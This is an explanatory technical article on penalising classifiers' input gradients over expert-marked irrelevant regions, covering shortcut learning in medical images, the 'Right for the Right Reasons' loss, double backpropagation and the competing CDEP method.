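# Penalising a model for relying on input regions that experts mark as irrelevant

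## Why would an expert need to tell a model what to ignore?

A supervised machine learning model, which learns from examples labelled with the right answer, can give right answers for reasons that fail outside the data its developers used to train and test it. To address this, a domain expert, such as a radiologist, marks the parts of a training example that should have no bearing on the answer. Training then rewards the model for correct answers and penalises it to the extent that the marked parts influence its output. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gave this technique its first general form for neural networks.

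### Several rules can fit the same labels

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Developers train it by showing it labelled examples, computing a loss (a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability) and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it. This procedure uses no information about why a label is correct. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable in which a father on a motorway bridge teaches his son what a sports car is by calling out whenever one passes. The father is right every time, but the boy concludes that sports cars are red cars, because that rule fits all the examples he heard.

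A made-up image of nine grey pixels, three by three, shows the same thing in numbers. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The centre pixel, c, turns white when the lung contains fluid. The top-left pixel, t, turns white when the image carries the metal tag of a certain hospital. Suppose that every pneumonia patient in the training data came from that hospital and every healthy person from elsewhere, so that t and c are both 1 for the sick and both 0 for the healthy. Take a simple model that computes the log-odds of pneumonia (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) as

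log-odds = a·t + b·c − 2.5

Any two weights a and b that add up to 5 give the same outputs on the training images. The sick get log-odds of 2.5, or about a 92% probability of being sick, and the healthy get −2.5, or about 8%. The loss depends only on the sum, so the labels don't determine how the model should divide it between a and b.

The choice matters at a hospital that uses no tags. A sick patient there has t = 0 and c = 1. The model with a = 0 and b = 5 still gives 92%, but the model with a = 4 and b = 1 gives 18% and misses the disease. The fluid is a core feature, which means it bears on the label for a reason the expert accepts. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. The usual remedies for overfitting do not help much. Penalising large weights, for instance, would lead to a = 2.5 and b = 2.5, because the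 penalty does not depend on which pixel is the lung.

Ross and colleagues created a version of this problem for a real network, using images of five by five coloured pixels divided into two classes. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image. The network learned the corner rule each time they trained it from new random parameters, but when they penalised it for using the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. So the labels didn't determine which rule the network learned, and training without the penalty led to the corner rule regardless of which rule anyone wanted.

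Developers normally check a model on a test set, a portion of the data kept out of training. If they split the data at random, the tag appears with pneumonia in the test images just as it does in the training images, and every model whose weights add up to 5 gets the same score.

### The asthma rule

Ross and colleagues motivate their method with a case from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in detail in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The goal of a large study was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. (Ross and colleagues give the target as readmission to hospital, but in the original account it is death.) Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model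 ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Another system in the study was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the labels recorded deaths under the treatment patients had received, and the model was supposed to help decide who would receive that treatment. A hospital that trusted the rule would have been more likely to send asthmatics home. Testing on held-out patients from the same records could not have exposed the error, because those patients had received the same care.

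The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had found it too, though nobody could look inside them to check. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could correct that error by setting a single weight to zero or making it positive. Caruana and colleagues stress that the asthma error was fixable even in the networks, for example by removing that feature and retraining, but the team worried about what else the networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to records of 14,199 patients, the asthma pattern came back, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns too.

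Asthma is an awkward example for this technique because doctors think it makes pneumonia more dangerous. Telling a model to ignore asthma would remove the harmful rule but also discard a warning sign. Caruana and colleagues could reverse asthma's effect in their model, whereas experts who mark an input as irrelevant can only tell the model to give it no effect.

### Hospital tags in chest X-rays

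An analyst can delete the asthma column from a table of patient data, but an X-ray has no separate column for the hospital that took it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University's network. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can exceed both because a model gains a great deal on the mixture by rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

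Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled version. They drew 10,000 patients from each institution, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on held-out data but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the network scored lower there with all four unequal splits than with the equal one.

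A separate network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. This is the source of the hospital tag that introductions to the subject often mention, but the evidence about the token concerns this network, not the one that looked for pneumonia. The images also contained many other clues. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. An expert who marked only the token as irrelevant would leave most of these clues in place.

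*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives more direct evidence from networks that detect disease. Many early COVID-19 models learned from positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections separated the labels perfectly. One of the datasets DeGrave and colleagues assembled this way paired 408 positive images, mostly from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They trained many networks because, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, randomness in training means that one published method can produce a range of models. Average AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images and, depending on the training data, 0.70 or 0.76 on images from elsewhere.

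DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of a patient without it. They report that, for the patient without the disease, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from odds of about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is only one pair of images, but it shows that an edit no doctor would care about can change the network's diagnosis.

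Testing at another hospital catches such failures only if the shortcut doesn't work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as readily in outside images as in images from the source they were trained on, and could use either in place of signs of disease in both. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to report a collapsed lung when it finds a drain. It will do well at any hospital that treats the condition, but badly on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two public datasets dropped once the images with drains were left out. A test set can show whether a network relies on the shortcut only if it contains cases where the shortcut or the disease is present without the other,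 and somebody has to know enough medicine to look for them.

### Attribution, input gradient and mask

To use that knowledge in training, developers need to express both the expert's judgement and the model's behaviour as one number for each input. The nine-pixel image is enough to define the terms. The table shows a sick patient at the hospital with tags and the bad model from above, with a = 4 and b = 1.

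| Pixel | Value in the image | Input gradient of the log-odds | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (tag) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Centre (lung) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution is a score for each input that says how much it influenced the model's output. Researchers often call the full set of scores an explanation and, for images, draw it as a heatmap, or saliency map. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Brightening the tag pixel by 0.01 raises the log-odds by 0.04, while brightening the lung pixel by the same amount raises them by 0.01. The gradient is the same for every image in this model, but in a neural network it varies from image to image and describes the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the given image.

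The evidence from real X-rays is less clear. The heatmaps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* highlight the lower lungs, as a doctor would hope, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The paper describes these as possible shortcuts, which is fairly cautious given that the evidence consists of heatmaps.

The mask has the same layout as the input, with a 1 for each input the expert marked irrelevant and a 0 for every other input. The inputs with a 1 form the marked region, which here is a single pixel. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zech and colleagues used, the mask has 50,176 entries. Multiplying the gradient by the mask entry by entry leaves only the 4 at the tag, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues adds a term to the loss that grows with the square of this remaining value.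 If training drives a to zero and the outputs on the training images stay the same, b has to be 5. Both the labels and the mark are needed to single out this model.

### What a mark asserts

An expert who marks part of an input as irrelevant is claiming only that it should not change the answer for that example. The same corner of the frame may hold a token in one X-ray and part of a shoulder in the next. Ross and colleagues add that many features matter only in the context of particular examples, so a single list of irrelevant inputs for the whole dataset would often be wrong. They also prefer penalising the model's use of marked inputs to deleting them, because people's marks may be imprecise.

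A 0 in the mask means only that the expert has not marked that pixel as irrelevant. The seven blank pixels in the table are 0 in the mask, even though they are as useless for diagnosis as the tag.

Experts could instead mark what is relevant, and the model could be pushed to have large gradients there, but it is hard to say how large. In the good model, with a = 0 and b = 5, the gradient of the probability (rather than the log-odds) at the lung pixel is about 0.35 for the sick patient, whom the model gives 92%. For a borderline image with a half-bright lung pixel and no tag, which the model gives 50%, it is 1.25. The lung is equally relevant in both images, but the gradient is smaller in the first because the model is already sure, and a small change in brightness hardly moves a probability close to 1. Ross and colleagues give this as their reason for penalising gradients on irrelevant inputs,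 since nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be for a relevant input, but for an irrelevant one it should be zero.

### Two earlier ideas

Penalties of this kind were used before experts marked which inputs to ignore. To help networks carry over better from training data to test data, Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term to the loss that discouraged the outputs from changing when any input changed slightly. Their method needed no expert and corresponds roughly to a mask with a 1 in every position. On the nine-pixel image, such a penalty would again favour weights of 2.5 and 2.5, since it treats the lung and the tag alike.

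The practice of asking people for more than a label came from work on text. To learn from fewer labelled documents, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators label each document and highlight the passages that supported the label, which they called rationales. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, described rationales as hints and modelled how an annotator who knows the right rule would choose what to highlight. A rationale marks evidence for a label but doesn't show whether the rest of the document matters. Ross and colleagues kept the idea of collecting annotations, but asked people to mark what was irrelevant and used those marks to decide which gradients to penalise.

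## How does a mark become a term in the training loss?

Ross and colleagues add the expert's marks to the usual training loss as one extra term. Their full loss is

loss = right answers + λ₁ · right reasons + λ₂ · small parameters

where

right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ

right reasons = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

small parameters = Σᵢ θᵢ²

The index n runs over the training examples, k over the classes, j over the inputs of one example and i over the model's parameters θ. The model gives class k a probability of pₙₖ on example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Input j of example n has the value xₙⱼ and the mask entry Aₙⱼ. Developers choose the two strengths, λ₁ and λ₂.

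The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Since y is 1 only for the correct class, each example adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that class. A probability of 0.982 adds 0.018 to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The third term is the ordinary penalty on large parameters. Ross and colleagues set its weight, λ₂, to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

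The marks appear only in the second term. For each example, training adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities and calculates the gradient of this sum with respect to each input, which is how fast the sum changes as that input changes. It then multiplies the gradients by the mask, which removes those of unmarked inputs, and squares the rest, so a marked input counts the same whether it pushes the model towards a class or away from it. An example without marks adds nothing to this term, so developers can train on marked and unmarked examples together.

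### A model with two inputs

A logistic model computes log-odds of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts them into a probability p that the answer is yes. In one training example, the inputs are x = (1, 1), the label is yes, and an expert has marked the second input as irrelevant. Models with weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) both reach log-odds of 4 on this example, or a probability of 0.982, so their cross-entropy is the same. The penalty on large parameters is slightly lower for the first model, which is the wrong one because it relies mostly on the irrelevant input. The squared weights add up to 10 for the first model and 16 for the second, so at λ₂ = 0.0001 the penalties are 0.0010 and 0.0016.

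The right-reasons term separates them. The two class probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the gradient of their summed logarithms with respect to the second input is

(1 − p)·w₂ − p·w₂ = (1 − 2p)·w₂

For weights (1, 3) this is −0.964 × 3, or −2.89, and its square is 8.36. For weights (4, 0) both are zero. Even a λ₁ of 0.001 adds 0.0084 to the first model's loss, about fourteen times the advantage its smaller weights gave it.

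The two models differ when the second input no longer matches the first. At x = (1, −1), the model with weights (1, 3) gives a probability of 0.12, while the model with weights (4, 0) still gives 0.982. The input gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the line where the predicted probability is 0.5. The first model's boundary is slanted, so changing the second input can move a point across it. When the second component of the gradient is zero, the boundary is parallel to the second input's axis, so changing the marked input cannot alter the decision.

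### Why the loss uses summed logarithms

The 2017 loss could have penalised the gradient of another output. The table gives the squared gradient at the marked input for four choices of output, using the model with weights (1, 3). In the right-hand column the second input is −1/3, which makes the log-odds zero.

| Output whose gradient is squared | At x = (1, 1), p = 0.982 | At x = (1, −1/3), p = 0.5 |
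|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| Log probability of yes | 0.003 | 2.25 |
| Log probabilities of yes and no, summed | 8.36 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 9 | 9 |

The gradient of the plain probability is p(1 − p)·w₂, which shrinks as p approaches 1. Training makes models confident on their training examples, so a penalty on this gradient would shrink even if the weight on the marked input stayed at 3. If the plain probabilities were summed over the classes first, the penalty would always be zero, because the sum is always 1 and so its gradient is zero.

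Nearly all of the 8.36 comes from the class that the model rejects. The gradient of its log probability, log(1 − p), is −p·w₂, which is largest in magnitude when the model is most confident. Using the log probability of the winning class alone wouldn't help, because its gradient, (1 − p)·w₂, still vanishes as the model becomes confident.

Ross and colleagues' justification is more practical. They report that log probabilities worked best, and that summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary. They also call the two versions comparable, which is surprising because the penalties in the left-hand column differ by a factor of almost 3,000. One possible reason is that the penalty has much of its effect early in training, when the model is not yet confident and the two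 penalties are closer in size.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) analyse a penalty on the gradient of the loss. For a linear model with squared error, they show that the penalty equals the loss multiplied by the squared weight on the unwanted feature. It is therefore zero for every model that fits the data exactly, including one that relies only on the unwanted feature. They attribute this form to earlier work, but Ross and colleagues' 2017 formula sums the log probabilities over all classes, so it stays large when a confident, correct model depends on a marked input.

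The summed form has a blind spot of its own. It is zero at p = 0.5, where the model's probability is in fact most sensitive to the marked input. With weights (1, 3), raising the second input by 0.1 at that point moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.57, and the penalty does not register this at all. The same happens with more than two classes. If zₖ is the model's raw score for class k, before conversion to a probability, and there are K classes, the gradient of the summed logarithms is

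Σₖ (1 − K·pₖ) · ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ

and every factor in brackets is zero when the model gives each class a probability of 1/K.

A model can therefore lower the penalty by making less confident predictions, as well as by not using the marked input. Weights of (−3, 3) give log-odds of zero at x = (1, 1), so the penalty there is zero even though the marked input has a weight of 3. The cross-entropy rules this solution out because it rises from 0.018 to 0.69.

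### Shrinking gradients, and shrinking them softly

If we rewarded large gradients on relevant inputs instead of shrinking those on irrelevant ones, we would not know how large they should be, and a bad model could earn the reward by scaling up its weights. For example, multiplying the weights (1, 3) by four gives (4, 12), which makes the gradient on the unmarked input as large as the good model's. But the boundary does not move, and the model still relies three times as heavily on the marked input as on the unmarked one.

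Ross and colleagues also made the penalty soft, so a model can still use a marked input if doing so reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty. Suppose an expert marks an input by mistake, and for some patient it is the only evidence, so that x = (0, 1) with the label yes. If the input were deleted, the two-input model would give yes a probability of 0.5. If training instead minimises the cross-entropy plus the gradient penalty on this one example, the probability is about 0.94 with λ₁ = 0.01 and about 0.67 with λ₁ = 1. Developers who trust the marks more can therefore choose a larger λ₁.

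Another option was to alter the marked inputs during training and require the model to give the same answer. Ross and colleagues avoided this because someone would have to decide how to alter the inputs sensibly in each domain. Penalising the gradient requires no such decision, but a model can have a small gradient at the training example and still respond to larger changes in the marked inputs.

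### A derivative of a derivative

The right-reasons term requires an attribution for every marked example on each pass over the training data, so the attribution must be fast to compute. Ross and colleagues timed input gradients against LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On small images of digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. They offer these timings only as a rough guide, but at those speeds one pass over 50,000 images would take about 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with the gradient.

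To reduce the penalty, training changes the model's parameters. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so training needs the derivative of that derivative with respect to the parameters. In the logistic example, the penalty is (1 − 2p)²·w₂², where p depends on both weights. At weights (1, 3) and x = (1, 1), the penalty's derivative is 6.19 with respect to w₂ and 0.61 with respect to w₁. A training step moves each weight against its derivative, so the penalty mostly reduces w₂, the weight on the marked input. It also reduces w₁ a little, because a less confident model has a smaller penalty.

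Neural networks use the same principle with more layers. A forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation treats this backward pass as a further part of the computation and differentiates through it as well. Software now does this automatically, without ever building the full table of second derivatives. Fel and colleagues give a few lines for a related penalty in PyTorch, a widely used library. Adapted to the 2017 loss, they become:

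```
x.requires_grad_()
logp = log_softmax(model(x), dim=1)
grad = torch.autograd.grad(logp.sum(), x, create_graph=True)[0]
reasons = ((mask * grad) ** 2).sum()
loss = nll_loss(logp, y, reduction="sum") + lam * reasons
loss.backward()
```

The third line runs the first backward pass, down to the inputs, and `create_graph=True` records the operations in that pass. The last line uses this record to run the second backward pass, which gives the derivatives for the parameters. Developers usually let the optimiser apply the penalty on large parameters.

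*Interpretations are useful* (2019), which proposes a competing attribution method, objects that this approach needs every component of the network to be twice differentiable. Many networks, including those of Ross and colleagues, contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the penalty might seem to give no training signal.

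*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) explains why a penalty on input gradients can train a ReLU network. While the network's units keep the same on-off pattern, the gradient of a raw score with respect to the inputs is a product of the weights in successive layers. Changing a weight changes this product, so the penalty has a gradient with respect to the weights that training can follow. The input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, which could make training unstable, but averaging over a batch of examples smooths the jumps. Etmann demonstrates this on a tiny network fitted to a sine curve.

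The penalty moderately increases the computation needed for training. By Etmann's count, a training step in a network of L layers takes 2L − 1 large linear operations, such as multiplying by a layer's weights. Penalising an input gradient other than the gradient of the loss raises this to 5L − 2. For the networks of Ross and colleagues, which had three layers of weights, the count rises from 5 to 13. The ratio approaches 2.5 as networks get deeper. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports a similar slowdown on ISIC, a collection of skin-cancer images, where training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as standard training.

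Summing over classes before differentiating also saves computation, though Ross and colleagues do not give this as a reason. For a three-layer network with ten classes, a straightforward implementation that squared each class's gradient separately would need 85 operations instead of 13.

The penalty's memory use is less clear. According to *Interpretations are useful*, even the simplest gradient-based penalties more than double the memory needed, while the rival attribution, which is computed in the forward pass, adds only a small constant amount. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) disputes this comparison. It found that the gradient penalty ran faster and used less memory than the rival on the skin-cancer images when all methods ran under identical conditions, and it traced the rival's apparent speed to preprocessing. Both papers promote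 their own methods, but they agree that training with the gradient penalty is slower than training on labels alone.

### Two datasets with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data in which they had planted a shortcut. To make Decoy MNIST, they added a grey square of four by four pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, from white for a 0 to nearly black for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random.

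Without the squares, their network classified 98% of the training digits and 96% of the test digits correctly. With the squares, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. In one case it misclassified a 7 as a 3, and both LIME and the input gradient highlighted the square in the corner. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues suggest it did so because the rule about shades is not especially simple and the digits are not especially hard. When they set the mask to 1 on the squares and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without squares.

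This experiment needs a separate mask for each image because the square can be in any of the four corners. A single mask for the whole dataset would either miss most of the squares or cover all four corners.

Each of the 100 examples in the second dataset, Iris-Cancer, combines 30 measurements from a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, paired so that each class of tumour always comes with the same species of iris. The task is to tell the classes apart, and the flower measurements are the shortcut. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained with the four flower columns marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without those columns in the test data.

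Iris-Cancer mainly confirms that the penalty can have the same effect as deleting four columns, which would have been simpler. Both tests are also easier than the problem a hospital would face. The researchers knew where the shortcut was in every example, so their masks were exact, and they had test data in which the shortcut did not work. The results show that the loss can steer a small network away from a known shortcut when the marks are perfect.

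### Choosing the strength when validation data share the shortcut

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by training several models and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. This method fails if the validation set has the same shortcut as the training set. On Decoy MNIST, choosing by accuracy would probably favour the wrong model, one with λ₁ at or near zero, because the misled network did better on images with informative squares (99.6%) than the ordinary network did on clean training digits (98%).

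To choose λ₁, Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy is about the same size as the right-reasons term multiplied by λ₁. This balance is meant to keep training from settling on a solution that fits the labels but violates the marks, or one that ignores the labels. In their tests, this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference. In most of their experiments, this method led to a λ₁ of 1,000.

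That number looks very large compared with the logistic example, where the penalty was already far larger than the cross-entropy at a λ₁ of 1. This is probably because the plot behind the recommendation compares the two terms at the start of training. An untrained network gives every class a similar probability, and the gradient of the summed logarithms is zero when the probabilities are equal, so the penalty is small and needs a large multiplier to match the cross-entropy.

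*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), a paper on penalties that make models fairer, measures the terms at the end of training instead. It suggests first training a model without the penalty, then trying strengths close to that model's validation loss divided by its penalty. For the logistic model with weights (1, 3), this would be 0.018 divided by 8.36, or about 0.002. The strengths given by the two recipes can differ by several orders of magnitude, so anyone who balances the terms should note when in training they measured them. For the gradient penalty, the 2017 experiments support only measurement at the start.

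In theory, the penalty's strength may hardly matter. Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear model, if some model minimises the task loss without using the unwanted feature, a penalty of any positive strength selects exactly the models that do so. The condition fails for the logistic example, because its cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) reports no significant trend in error as the strength varied, for a two-layer network on an artificial regression task with constraints known to be correct. This held for each of three training methods, none of which used the 2017 loss.

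When training stops after a finite number of steps, a network can end up using a mixture of rules. Ross and colleagues found this on the coloured images from the earlier example, where a network could use either the corners or the top row. As they varied λ₁ and the number of marked images, the network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of settings, rather than switching from one to the other at a threshold. A penalty that is too weak can therefore leave a model that still depends partly on the shortcut.

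If the penalty is too strong, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing. Results on Decoy MNIST became erratic once the penalty was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. Ross later plotted a two-input problem in which the penalty covered both inputs and dominated the loss. Training pushed the network's gradients to zero where it could, usually near the edges of the training data, and this distorted the decision boundary.

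### Finding other rules without marks

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues use the same loss to produce several models that work for different reasons, and let an expert choose among them. Their method, find-another-explanation, starts with a model trained without any mask. For each training example, it then marks the inputs whose gradients are large, which in most experiments meant at least 67% of the largest gradient in that example. This usually marked between 2% and 5% of the inputs. The method then trains a new model on the same data with these marks, adds marks where the new model's gradients are large, and repeats the process until accuracy drops or the attributions stop changing.

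For the logistic model with weights (1, 3), the first round would mark only the second input, because the gradient on the first is a third as large. The next model would then have to rely on the first input. Training these two models requires no expert, but someone still has to examine them and decide which one to use.

On the coloured images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third model, trained with both rules marked and λ₁ raised from 1,000 to 1,000,000, had noisy attributions and low accuracy, as expected when no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy of the network trained on clean digits, although some models from the last round used the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On a set of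 online posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from round to round and mostly still made sense, but test accuracy was unstable.

The 2017 paper concludes that once the process stops, it has covered the space of possible models. Ross's 2018 thesis says only that it may have, and gives a counterexample with two inputs. Both inputs are positive in one class and negative in the other, so either input alone can separate the classes. But the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are then large, so the method marks both inputs, and the second model is penalised equally for using either, which doesn't push it towards one over the other.

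To avoid this, Ross trains the models at the same time and adds a term that grows when their input gradients point in the same or opposite directions. For two gradients v and w the term is

(v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w) + 0.000001)

The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, with a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. In the example with two inputs, one model learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one, so each relied on a single input.

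## Which measure of reliance should be penalised?

The gradient that the 2017 loss penalises can be zero at a marked input even when the model depends heavily on that input. Suppose a network adds

4 · [ReLU(2t) − ReLU(2t − 1)]

to the log-odds of pneumonia, where t is the brightness of the hospital tag, from 0 to 1. This term rises from 0 to 4 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 4. On an image with a white tag (t = 1) the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too, although painting the tag black would lower the log-odds by 4. Researchers have proposed several other quantities to penalise, and also ways to teach a model to ignore a region without penalising anything.

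### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition splits every number inside a network into a part β, which comes from a chosen group of inputs, and a remainder γ. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) takes the marked region as the group and penalises β at the output, a method it calls contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) give the rules for computing the split in each kind of layer in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*.

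At the input, β contains the marked pixels and γ the unmarked ones. A layer with weights W and a bias b (a constant that the layer adds) turns them into

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

so each part receives a share of the bias in proportion to its size. A ReLU then gives

β″ = ReLU(β′)

γ″ = ReLU(β′ + γ′) − ReLU(β′)

After every layer, the two parts add up to the layer's ordinary output.

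In the network with the flat response, the tag is the only input to both ReLU units, so it receives the whole bias. At t = 1, the first unit has a β of 2 and the second has a β of 2 − 1 = 1. The output adds four times their difference, so the tag gets a score of 4, which is how much the output would fall without the tag. The input gradient at the same point is zero.

These rules can also miss a dependence. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3c − 2t), where c is the lung pixel, t is the tag pixel, and both equal 1. The tag's part is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the lung's part becomes 1 − 0 = 1. Contextual decomposition therefore gives the tag no importance in this unit, although removing the tag would raise the unit's value from 1 to 3. The gradient with respect to the tag is −2, so it does reveal the dependence here.

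The CDEP loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ |β of the marked region − target|

where the sum runs over examples, marked groups and classes, and the target for an irrelevant region is zero. (The 2019 paper first rescales the scores into probabilities.) Because β comes out of a forward pass, training needs only ordinary first derivatives. Developers can also freeze the early layers of a network that someone else has trained and adjust only the last few, without sending any gradient back to the input. Singh and colleagues put the cost of computing β at about one extra forward pass.

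The savings depend on that freezing. *Interpretations are useful* timed the methods on a small network for Decoy MNIST, with all layers being trained. One pass over the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP also used the most memory, 0.068 gigabytes against 0.046 for the gradient penalty. Their accuracy was similar, at 97.2% for CDEP and 99.0% for the gradient penalty.

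Because β is calculated for a group of inputs, developers can also penalise individual pixels without penalising combinations of them. The same paper tested this on digits whose colour indicated their class in training but was inverted in the test. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so the penalty applied to randomly sampled single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, whereas the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing. An accuracy of 31% is still poor for digit recognition, but the result shows a use of group scores that the input gradient can't match.

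### Coloured patches in images of skin lesions

The main test of CDEP on real images used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer.

The researchers made the masks for this experiment with a standard program instead of having doctors draw them. The program divided each image into segments of similar colour, and the researchers marked the segments whose colour differed clearly from light skin. They trained only the last layers of VGG-16, an image network already trained on everyday photographs. They tested it on all the held-out images and, separately, on those without patches. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers that the network finds with the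 share of its cancer alarms that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard training, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP came first in every column, but by small margins. On images without patches, its AUC was 0.02 higher than with standard training and 0.01 higher than with simply leaving patched images out of the training data. The standard deviations were below 0.006, so the differences may well be real, though there were only three runs.

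Under standard training, performance drops from 0.93 on all images to 0.87 on those without patches. The network that never saw a patch in training drops almost as far, from 0.93 to 0.88, so the patched lesions are probably easier to recognise as benign for reasons besides the patches. Neither test set includes a cancer with a patch beside it, which is the most important case, because the dataset has none.

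The gradient penalty's poor score is weak evidence against it. Memory limits forced the researchers to train it on 16 images at a time with a very low learning rate (the size of each training step), and they could not search widely for better settings. They still conclude that penalising gradients makes it harder for the model to learn relevant features. A later comparison on similar images, described below, found no such effect.

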